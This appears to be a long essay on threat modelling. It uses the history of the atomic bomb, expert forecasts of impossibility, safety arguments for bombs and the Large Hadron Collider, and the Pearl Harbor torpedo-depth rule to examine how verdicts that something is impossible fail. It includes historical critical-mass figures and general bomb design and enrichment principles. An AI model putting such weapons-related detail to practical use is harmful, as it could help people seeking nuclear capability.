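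*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) begins with the arguments that "seemed to exclude" a bomb. Frisch and Peierls accept that a block of ordinary uranium won't sustain a chain reaction and that slow neutrons cannot make an effective bomb. A slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to find a nucleus, and in that time the heated uranium would burst its container and spread out, so the explosion would be no better than an ordinary one.

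Each argument depends on uranium-238 or on slow neutrons. Removing the uranium-238 also removed the need for slow neutrons, because fast neutrons could split uranium-235 before anything else absorbed them. By the memorandum's figures, the number of fast neutrons would grow about 2.7-fold every four billionths of a second. At that rate, one neutron could multiply to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium within a quarter of a millionth of a second.

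To find the size of the bomb, Frisch and Peierls assumed a fission cross-section of 10 barns, a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and 2.3 neutrons per fission. These figures gave a mean free path of 2.6 centimetres. By Peierls's formula, the critical radius was 0.8 times that, or 2.1 centimetres, so the critical mass was about 600 grams, in a sphere the size of a golf ball. They suggested using about a kilogram for a bomb.

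They then checked whether anyone could obtain a kilogram of uranium-235. A German chemist, Klaus Clusius, had recently found that a gas between a hot surface and a cold one partly separates into its isotopes. The two men estimated that 100,000 tubes working on this principle could produce 100 grams a day. The plant would be large, but a country at war could imagine building it.

Peierls later said that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached similar answers, and that he and Frisch were unusual only in asking the questions. Bohr's objection had put others off asking. Separating tonnes of uranium-235 seemed hopeless, so physicists had little reason to calculate how much a bomb needed, and without the calculation nobody knew that it needed far less.

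### Why a large error did not matter

The estimated critical mass of 600 grams was about 77 times too small. The true fission cross-section for fast neutrons is 1.24 barns, about an eighth of the assumed value, and the true density of uranium is about 19 grams per cubic centimetre. Since the critical mass varies inversely with the cube of the cross-section, correcting those two numbers alone raises the estimate to nearly 190 kilograms. The real figure is lower, at 46 kilograms, partly because the calculation ignored scattering. Neutrons that bounce around inside the ball have more chances to cause a fission before they escape.

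Historians of physics disagree about whether 10 barns was a sensible guess. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends it as not unreasonable at the time. Mark Chadwick suspects that Frisch and Peierls were influenced by a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns, although that measurement covered every kind of collision with ordinary uranium. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is harsher, noting that 10 barns was twenty times the known value. Frisch later called his figure "vastly optimistic".

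The best measurement available would have misled Frisch and Peierls more seriously. Merle Tuve, in Washington, had published results in 1939 that implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235, about a third of the true value. With that figure, the memorandum's calculation gives a critical mass of about nine tonnes, and they might well have dropped the idea. They asked the right question, but they were also partly lucky, because a careful physicist could have asked it too and been reassured by the published data.

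The British government set up the MAUD Committee to look into the memorandum. James Chadwick, a member, noticed that 10 barns was far above Tuve's result. He suspected Tuve's result was too low, because theory suggested a figure near 1.7 barns. He started new measurements at Liverpool. Mark Chadwick lists the values behind the later estimates.

| Estimate for a bare ball of uranium-235 | Fission cross-section (barns) | Critical mass |
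|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 10 | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, most likely case | 2 | 9 kg |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, pessimistic case | 1.5 | 43 kg |
| Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, April 1943 | 1.5 | 60 kg |
| Modern value | 1.24 | 46 kg |

The MAUD Committee's two cases show how steeply the critical mass varies with the inputs. The inputs in the pessimistic case were only 17 to 30 per cent lower than in the likely case, but the critical mass was nearly five times as large.

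The conclusion held because an aeroplane could carry any of these amounts. In November 1941 the US National Academy of Sciences could only estimate the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms, but it was still almost certain that a bomb would work. That autumn James Chadwick told American visitors that there was a 99 per cent chance of an explosive reaction if someone could supply pure uranium-235.

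The error greatly affected how long it would take to produce enough uranium-235. At 100 grams a day, the plant in the memorandum would need ten days to produce a kilogram, but 460 days to produce 46 kilograms. The tubes also turned out not to work with uranium hexafluoride, the gas Frisch and Peierls had proposed, so engineers had to find other methods. The memorandum was right that a bomb was possible, but it greatly underestimated how hard one would be to build.

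### What Heisenberg knew

Historians still dispute what Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in Germany's uranium project, believed about the critical mass. Much of the evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. On the night they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg gave Otto Hahn a rough argument for a critical mass of a tonne or more. He assumed that the neutrons, moving at random, had to stay inside the ball of uranium for 80 doublings, which would require a radius of about nine mean free paths. This requirement is far too strict, because many neutrons can escape as long as the rest produce more than enough to replace them.

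Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, concludes from the recordings that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate a critical mass in 1945, and so had not worked on a bomb. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose, in the letter *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, argues that Heisenberg had mistakenly calculated that a bomb needed tonnes of uranium-235. In a more sympathetic account, the physicist Klaus Gottstein maintains that Heisenberg knew a bomb was possible in principle, judged the industrial effort out of reach during the war, and refrained from calculating a precise mass.

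Some evidence counts against a simple mistake as the explanation. A German army report of February 1942 gave a range of 10 to 100 kilograms, and at Farm Hall Hahn reminded Heisenberg that he used to speak of 50 kilograms. Just over a week after Hiroshima, Heisenberg presented a sound calculation in a lecture to the other prisoners. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, adds that historians have not properly understood an important wartime paper, which the Germans got back only in 1971.

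Heisenberg had most likely never worked through the bomb calculation carefully. If he had, he would hardly have given Hahn such a poor argument, and the speed with which he corrected it suggests that he could have worked out the theory earlier. The recordings do not show why he had not done so. He may have trusted a bad first guess, been absorbed in building a reactor, or preferred not to know.

The Allies did not know any of this during the war. Reed notes that Frisch and Peierls thought Germany might well be developing the same weapon and saw a counterthreat as the only effective reply. Allied investigators who followed the armies into Europe found that Germany was not close to completing a bomb. The fear was reasonable in 1940, but it helped start a race with Germany, which had largely dropped out by 1942.

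### Possible, but not easy

The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion. Most of the effort went into producing uranium-235 and plutonium. The uranium bomb was simple by comparison. It fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers were confident enough to skip a full test before it was dropped on Hiroshima.

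So Bohr had been largely right about the effort required but wrong to think no country would make it. The United States did, using well under 1 per cent of its economic output in those years. Germany, short of materials and under air attack, probably could not have. If Gottstein is right about Heisenberg, Heisenberg's judgement was sound for Germany but would have been dangerous to apply to the United States.

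Some parts of the work became easier than expected and others harder. Plutonium, which chemists at Berkeley discovered around the end of 1940, offered a way to avoid separating isotopes. Reactors can make it from the common uranium-238, and chemists can extract it because it is a different element. But the plutonium that reactors produced contained an isotope that splits spontaneously, which would have set off a gun-type bomb too early. Los Alamos had to abandon that design for plutonium and develop a much more difficult one that squeezed a ball of the metal with explosives.

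In an attack tree, a bomb needs both a working design and enough material. The events of 1940 and 1941 changed the mark on the design from "impossible" to "possible", but the material still cost billions. A government or terrorist group that already had 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would find a crude bomb fairly easy to build, so efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on controlling the material.

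### Four routes from "impossible" to "easy"

Capabilities that look impossible can become feasible in several ways, and some give defenders much more warning than others. The hardest to foresee is when someone replaces a premise of the argument for impossibility. Bohr was right about ordinary uranium, but Frisch and Peierls stopped assuming that the uranium had to be ordinary. Microscopists got round Abbe's limit in much the same way, by no longer lighting up neighbouring molecules together. A premise can also be false, as the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test discovered. Since a change of premise may take no more than a conversation between two people, a defender cannot count on noticing it. A defender can, however, list everything that an argument for impossibility assumes and ask which assumptions an adversary could change.

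Sometimes a plan lacks only one component. Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he needed an element that would sustain it, and the discovery of fission supplied one five years later. In such cases a defender can watch for the missing component. Szilard's patent described what the element would have to do, so anyone who had read it could have seen at once why Hahn's result mattered. But a component can also go unrecognised for years, as fission did in several laboratories.

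A capability may also come within reach because its cost falls by orders of magnitude. Enriching uranium in a modern gas centrifuge takes about a fiftieth of the electricity that the gaseous diffusion plants of the 1940s and 1950s used, and the equipment fits into a much smaller building. Centrifuges made enrichment easier to hide, and affordable for countries that could never have copied the American plants. Costs usually fall over years, so planners can often measure the trend and estimate when an attack will become affordable. But the expected cost can also fall suddenly. Frisch and Peierls's calculation greatly reduced the amount of separated isotope that a bomb seemed to need, although each gram was as expensive to separate as before.

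Finally, someone may show that a thing can be done, and others copy it. After Hobbs opened the Bramah lock, locksmiths knew that careful work on the sliders could succeed. Governments knew that a uranium bomb worked after Hiroshima, and the United States soon published a report describing in general terms how it had made the material. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. It is hard to say how much the knowledge alone helped them, because Soviet spies had obtained detailed designs and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But Frisch and Peierls had feared that even a hint would help, and according to Reed, they wanted their memorandum kept secret in case nobody in Germany had yet thought of the idea.

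## How often are verdicts of impossibility wrong, and how much doubt should remain?

Estimating how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible requires counting both their mistaken verdicts and their correct ones. Writers on technology have collected many cases like the atomic bomb, in which experts dismissed something that other people soon achieved. Correct verdicts are much harder to find, so a reader who relies on these collections may start to distrust every claim that something cannot be done.

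### Clarke's two kinds of failure

The best-known collection of such verdicts is in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Fabius Maximus reprints an abridged version of one chapter in *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* and the next chapter in *Arthur C. Clarke*. Clarke thought experts went wrong in two ways. Some had all the facts they needed but would not accept what followed from them, which he called a failure of nerve. Others reasoned well from what they knew but did not allow for a vital fact that was still undiscovered, which he called a failure of imagination.

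Clarke's most famous example of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb. Around the time the Wright brothers were building their powered aeroplane, Newcomb wrote that no possible combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He allowed that a new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might change this. But his claim covered every combination of known parts, and he could have examined only a few.

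Other critics did the arithmetic correctly but started from wrong assumptions. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of material needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies less than 1,500. He concluded that a shot at the Moon was impossible. But the fuel doesn't have to escape, because a rocket can burn nearly all of it close to the Earth and give the energy to a small payload. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell worked out that a round trip to the Moon would take a million tons of rocket for each pound of payload. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. Campbell had assumed such a slow acceleration that the rocket would waste most of its fuel fighting gravity.

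Clarke's example of a failure of imagination was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Within three years of Comte's death in 1857, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from the colours missing from its light.

Clarke summed up his cases in a law: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". This is a claim about how often such verdicts are wrong, but Clarke supported it mainly with a list of errors.

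### Correct verdicts and failed hopes

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or supposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems: squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube. All four verdicts still stand, and mathematicians later proved the three about geometry. Books about prediction rarely mention these verdicts because nothing notable happened afterwards. A commenter in the online discussion *Futurism's Track Record* warns that people who pick old predictions unsystematically may end up with the spectacularly wrong ones.

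Suppose experts have declared 1,000 things impossible and been wrong about 50 of them, an error rate of 5 per cent. A writer could fill a chapter with 20 of those errors. The chapter would look the same if the experts had made only 60 such declarations and been wrong about 50, an error rate of 83 per cent.

The anecdotes also leave out capabilities that scientists believed in and governments paid for, but that never arrived. In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin described a form of water, condensed inside very thin quartz tubes, that was thicker than ordinary water, froze at a lower temperature and boiled at a higher one. Western laboratories obtained it too, and in 1969 American chemists published a spectrum that matched no substance they knew and named the material polywater. The US military funded research, and a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater might convert the world's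 water into polywater. Then Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories found that his own sweat gave a very similar spectrum. The samples were ordinary water with impurities, and Deryagin withdrew his claim in 1973.

The hafnium bomb had a sounder basis. Some nuclei of hafnium-178 can stay in an excited state, known as an isomer, for decades. A gram of the isomer holds about 1.3 billion joules, as much as 300 kilograms of TNT, but normally releases it very slowly. In 1999 a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine had sped up the release. Researchers from three US national laboratories then tried a far more intense X-ray beam and saw no effect. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded further work, but nobody has made such a bomb.

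In 1999 the hafnium bomb was in much the same position as Leo Szilard's chain reaction in 1935. In both cases, physicists knew the energy was there, no law of nature forbade its release, and the plan lacked one component. Szilard's missing component turned out to be uranium, but no trigger for hafnium was found, so a threat model that treated every such gap as about to close would have been wrong about hafnium.

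### Scoring old forecasts

A fairer test is to score every forecast on an old list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?". About 45 per cent passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, lists the best and the worst. The judges gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite television, and the lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence.

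Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. If they meant that they expected that share to come true, they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser admits the wording is ambiguous but favours this reading because of a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener thought some of these had odds as high as five to one, or 83 per cent, so they must have thought the hundred on the first list even more likely.

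The successes were concentrated in computing and communications, where about 80 per cent of forecasts were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributes this to the steady improvement and falling cost of computing and communications, which anyone could already see in 1967. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same list, observes that someone who had extrapolated from the progress of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than occurred.

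Clarke's own record is similarly split. In an article written around 1970, he described possibilities for life in 2001, though he said he was not trying to predict which would happen. He foresaw a global electronic library, screens in the home that would bring up any newspaper, and the end of charges for long-distance calls. He also expected helicopters to move whole houses, and thought breeders could develop an intelligent animal, perhaps based on the chimpanzee, to do the housework.

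Forecasters did better in a later study. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti had removed qualifiers such as "if research goes well", so some of the scored statements were more definite than the original forecasts.

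Such figures depend heavily on how success is defined. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. But that study counted a forecast as a success only if the error in its date was within 30 per cent of the time ahead, so an event predicted for 20 years later had to happen between years 14 and 26. The military forecasts only had to come true by 2020.

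These studies mostly score claims that something would happen. There is much less evidence about how often claims that something would *not* happen are wrong, which is what someone relying on a feasibility assumption needs to know. Kott and Perconti's list includes a few such claims, all by one analyst, but the paper doesn't give their individual scores. One was that networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield, which was plainly wrong by 2020. Another was that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun, and none in service did. Kott and Perconti did not try to count the technologies that all the forecasters had missed, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their work.

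They also describe 18 forecasts about mental health care from 1981, half of which said that something would not happen. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 had proved correct. That is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the total does not show how many of the negative forecasts were correct.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to a direct test. It compares predictions by Americans with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change. Experts were no better than anyone else at predicting the future of their own field. This gives little support to Clarke's suspicion that great experts are especially unreliable, or to planners who accept a verdict of impossibility because an expert gave it. Still, predicting that nobody will do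 something is a weaker claim than saying that nobody can, so Wise's results don't give an error rate for verdicts of impossibility.

### Following a cost downwards

When an attack is possible but expensive, planners can do better than ask for opinions. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past costs predict future ones. Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, then

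yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. The shocks last, so a year of unexpectedly high costs raises the starting point for every later year. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, an analyst estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and continues at that rate. The expected squared error then grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate over time. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error whose effect on the forecast grows every year.

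Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the preceding five yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies until they changed the model so that part of one year's shock carried over into the next.

Solar panels show how uncertain a cost forecast can be. Their cost had been falling by about 10 per cent a year and stood at 82 cents per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond's model, based on 33 years of changes, gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to just over a dollar. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

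A defender can apply the same method to the price of an attack. Suppose an attack costs $1 million today and will become a serious threat at $10,000. If its cost falls as fast as the cost of solar panels did, it will reach $10,000 in about 46 years. If it falls as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did in Farmer and Lafond's data, it will get there in five and a half years.

The method can be used only after someone has made the thing several times and recorded what it cost. In 1940 there were no atomic bomb prices to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond had data on 66 technologies but dropped 13 because they showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. All 66 already worked, so the data contain no equivalent of the hafnium bomb, and we cannot infer from the success of their forecasts whether a device that nobody has built will ever exist.

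### Jumps in the record

An analyst might instead track a broader measure that predates the new machine, such as the speed of travel. This works badly if progress sometimes jumps. AI Impacts, a research group, measures such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a speed record has been rising by one knot a year and a new machine beats the expected record by 50 knots, the jump is 50 years.

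One of the group's examples overlaps with Clarke's. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead would be impossible for many years. "I think we can leave that out of our thinking," he said. According to AI Impacts (2015), the fastest way to carry a military payload across the Atlantic in 1945 was an aeroplane flying at 288 knots. In 1957 the Soviet R-7 missile could do it at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to around 500 years of progress at the previous rate. The threat was foreseeable from rockets, though not from aircraft speeds. The German V-2 had already flown 200 miles by 1945, and Clarke points out that anyone who knew the bomb's weight could have worked out that a rocket of about 200 tons would carry it between continents.

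AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one worth a century or more. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, uses a stricter test and counts ten events that abruptly and clearly added more than a century of progress. Large jumps do happen, but these figures overstate how common they are, because AI Impacts chose many of its cases for looking discontinuous.

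### The chance that the argument is wrong

None of these studies supplies a percentage that planners could use as the chance that a verdict of impossibility is wrong. Another approach is to ask how likely it is that the argument for impossibility contains a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) begins with a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound, so readers also have to allow for the possibility that it isn't.

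Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either X happens and A is true, or X happens and A is false. These cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up to P(X). The probability that X and A are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X given A, written P(X|A). Doing the same for the other case gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

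Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The first term is then 0.999 billionths, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

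The table shows how the result depends on the inputs.

| Probability if the argument is sound | Chance the argument is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

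An argument that something is strictly impossible leaves the same one-in-a-million chance as the report. The adjustment matters very little when the original estimate was 10 per cent. The bottom row describes an error that makes no difference. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery. Someone may be wrong to think the lottery is fair, but without a reason to suspect that it is rigged for Bob in particular, Bob's chance of winning stays the same. Anyone who admits that an argument may be flawed therefore also has to ask whether the likely flaws would make the event more probable.

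Ord and colleagues look for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 medical papers, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Neither figure is the failure rate required in the formula, because many flawed papers are never retracted and most rounding errors leave the conclusion intact. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

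Ord and colleagues also distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of being right given that the others are, the whole argument has about a 97 per cent chance of being right. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity keeps the Earth warm. Campbell's theory and arithmetic were fine, but he modelled an absurdly wasteful Moon rocket.

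### Two bomb calculations

American weapons scientists made two calculations that show why some arguments deserve more trust than others. During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Enough heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in a report known as LA-602. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, the year after the first nuclear test, though physicists had worked on the question since 1942.

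The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than radiation cooled it. LA-602 compares the two rates at each temperature and finds that the losses always exceed the gains. The margin narrows as the air gets hotter, but the losses fall to about 1.6 times the gains only at more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen reacts, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that it reacts very readily. They still called for more work, since the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

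The conclusion held. When the flash at the first test lasted longer than the chemist James Conant had expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

The United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equal to between 4 and 8 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15 million because they had miscalculated how its fuel would behave. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had allowed for neutrons turning lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as inert, but a fast enough neutron breaks it into helium and tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's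 crew died.

Both groups were expert in nuclear physics, so expertise doesn't explain the difference. The Castle Bravo designers needed a fairly exact number, which required a complete list of reactions, and any reaction they left out added error to the result. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only to show that one quantity stayed below another, so they could overestimate the danger at each step and their conclusion would still hold.

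Even so, a margin of 1.6 would have been poor protection on its own, because the omission at Castle Bravo threw the estimate off by a factor of two to four. The large gap in temperature made the physicists' conclusion about the bomb much safer, since that conclusion could hold even if they were badly wrong about nitrogen.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to a similar fear, that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One proposed danger was that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's accelerator near Geneva, would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a three-part argument against this. Several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have captured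 similar black holes made by cosmic rays, without harm. If black holes were both stable and uncharged, either they would grow too slowly to matter or those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise this design because each layer partly makes up for a failure of the one before it. If two arguments are independent and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. But arguments about the same machine often share assumptions. If a shared assumption has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, adding layers that rely on it cannot bring the chance of total failure below one in 10,000.

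Ord and colleagues then considered how reliable the safety case would have to be. The world had about 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the risk of destroying the Earth to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the safety case is seriously flawed, the probability of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

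This is persuasive against extreme confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may imply this, but nobody's understanding of physics is reliable enough to make it the right overall probability.

It is less persuasive as a reason to think the collider was dangerous. Most mistakes in a safety argument would not mean that the Earth is in danger, as the paper's own example illustrates. An earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in New York, had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When they corrected for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The flawed analysis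 had allowed up to two in a billion, so fixing the argument made the accelerator look safer.

### Can anyone claim a small probability?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not imply that every action should be forbidden, even though any argument might be flawed. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But there is no known way for this to happen, so they consider it just as likely that *not* dropping the pencil will destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out.

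The philosopher David Thorstad raises a related objection in a debate about longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Some longtermists argue that even a small chance of an enormous future is enough to dominate a decision, and suggest a figure such as 1 per cent. Thorstad objects that they often give no evidence for the figure. To show that anyone could make the same argument for any story, he invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. The stakes would be huge, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless incompatible stories about the future and at most one of them can be true, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities. He also notes that when a case needs several unsupported assumptions, we have to multiply their probabilities together. If three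 claims are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher and one of those Thorstad criticises, replies that when the stakes are high enough, showing a claim to be probably false does not make it safe to ignore. Its probability has to be negligible, and a critic who says it is negligible must support that claim too. Chappell says he was not offering 1 per cent as a finding, and he agrees that the time of carols is not remotely credible.

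The two positions are compatible, and threat modellers need both. Chappell is right that an attack shouldn't be marked "impossible" because it is unlikely, and Thorstad is right that an attack doesn't belong in the model just because someone can describe it and nobody can disprove it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, discusses the same worry as "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough imaginary disaster could be used to justify prohibiting almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That answers the objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but people who claim larger ones still have to justify them.

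Evidence can justify a small probability, and later evidence can reduce it. Enrico Fermi's ten per cent chance that fission would release neutrons was a guess, but it concerned a specific process that he could test, and Szilard's experiment confirmed it in an afternoon. For hafnium, the stored energy and one positive experiment might have justified a ten per cent chance that X-rays could trigger the energy's release. If the later experiment would have detected a real effect 99 times out of 100, its failure to find one should have reduced that chance to about one in 900.

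## How are defences circumvented once the assumption fails?

A planner can know how likely an assumption is to be false without knowing how the defence that relies on it would fail. Attackers usually change something the defender took for granted rather than overpower a barrier, so the barrier stays intact but no longer stops them. American admirals, British ministers and German cryptographers learned this in the Second World War, and designers of quantum links and memory chips have learned it since.

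### Pearl Harbor and the 75-foot rule

A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it levels out, so in shallow water it may bury itself in the mud. The US Navy counted on this at Pearl Harbor, the Pacific Fleet's base in Hawaii, although it knew that torpedo aircraft were a threat. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy ranked them second among the dangers to the base, behind bombers, according to the Navy's inquiry, published by the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946).

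In a letter of 15 February 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, explained the Navy's reasoning about torpedo nets at Pearl Harbor (Navy Department, *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). He wrote that planners could assume aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully, and preferably 150. The water was 84 to 90 feet deep at Taranto, where British aircraft had torpedoed Italian battleships in November 1940. Pearl Harbor was much shallower, so Stark saw less need for nets around the ships there. He also objected that the nets of the time were heavy and slow to lay, and that their moorings took up about 200 yards of a crowded harbour.

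Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, replied in *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (Kimmel, 1941) that he wanted no nets until someone developed a light one. Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the local naval district, also advised against them. According to *Pearl Harbor Attack*, a congressional report, one of his reasons was that the harbour was only 45 feet deep.

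The Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), a letter from Admiral Royal Ingersoll to the naval districts, partly withdrew the rule on 13 June. Ingersoll reported that some American and British torpedoes had dived considerably less than 75 feet, and that a few of those at Taranto might have been dropped in only 66 to 72 feet of water, so no depth could be assumed safe. But he added that an attack in 60 feet or more was "much more likely", and an officer with 45 feet of water could easily take that as reassurance. The Navy still put no nets around the battleships. Its one anti-torpedo net guarded the harbour entrance, and Kimmel thought submarines were the most likely attackers.

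The rule had been roughly right about the torpedoes of February 1941. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015) describes how Japanese engineers made it wrong. Their torpedoes normally plunged about 150 feet. By that summer, pilots had reduced this to about 66 feet by flying dangerously low and slow, but that was still twice the depth they needed. Tail rudders could lift an upright torpedo's nose as soon as it entered the water, but they would drive the torpedo deeper if it had rolled over in the air.

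The engineers added a pair of small fins, controlled by a gyroscope, that kept the torpedo from rolling as it fell. Wooden covers made the fins 30 times larger in the air and broke off when the torpedo hit the water. By early November, most test torpedoes plunged no more than 33 feet. The Japanese commanders accepted the results of a last trial, in which two out of three torpedoes ran properly and the third stuck in the mud. The final batch reached the fleet two days before it sailed.

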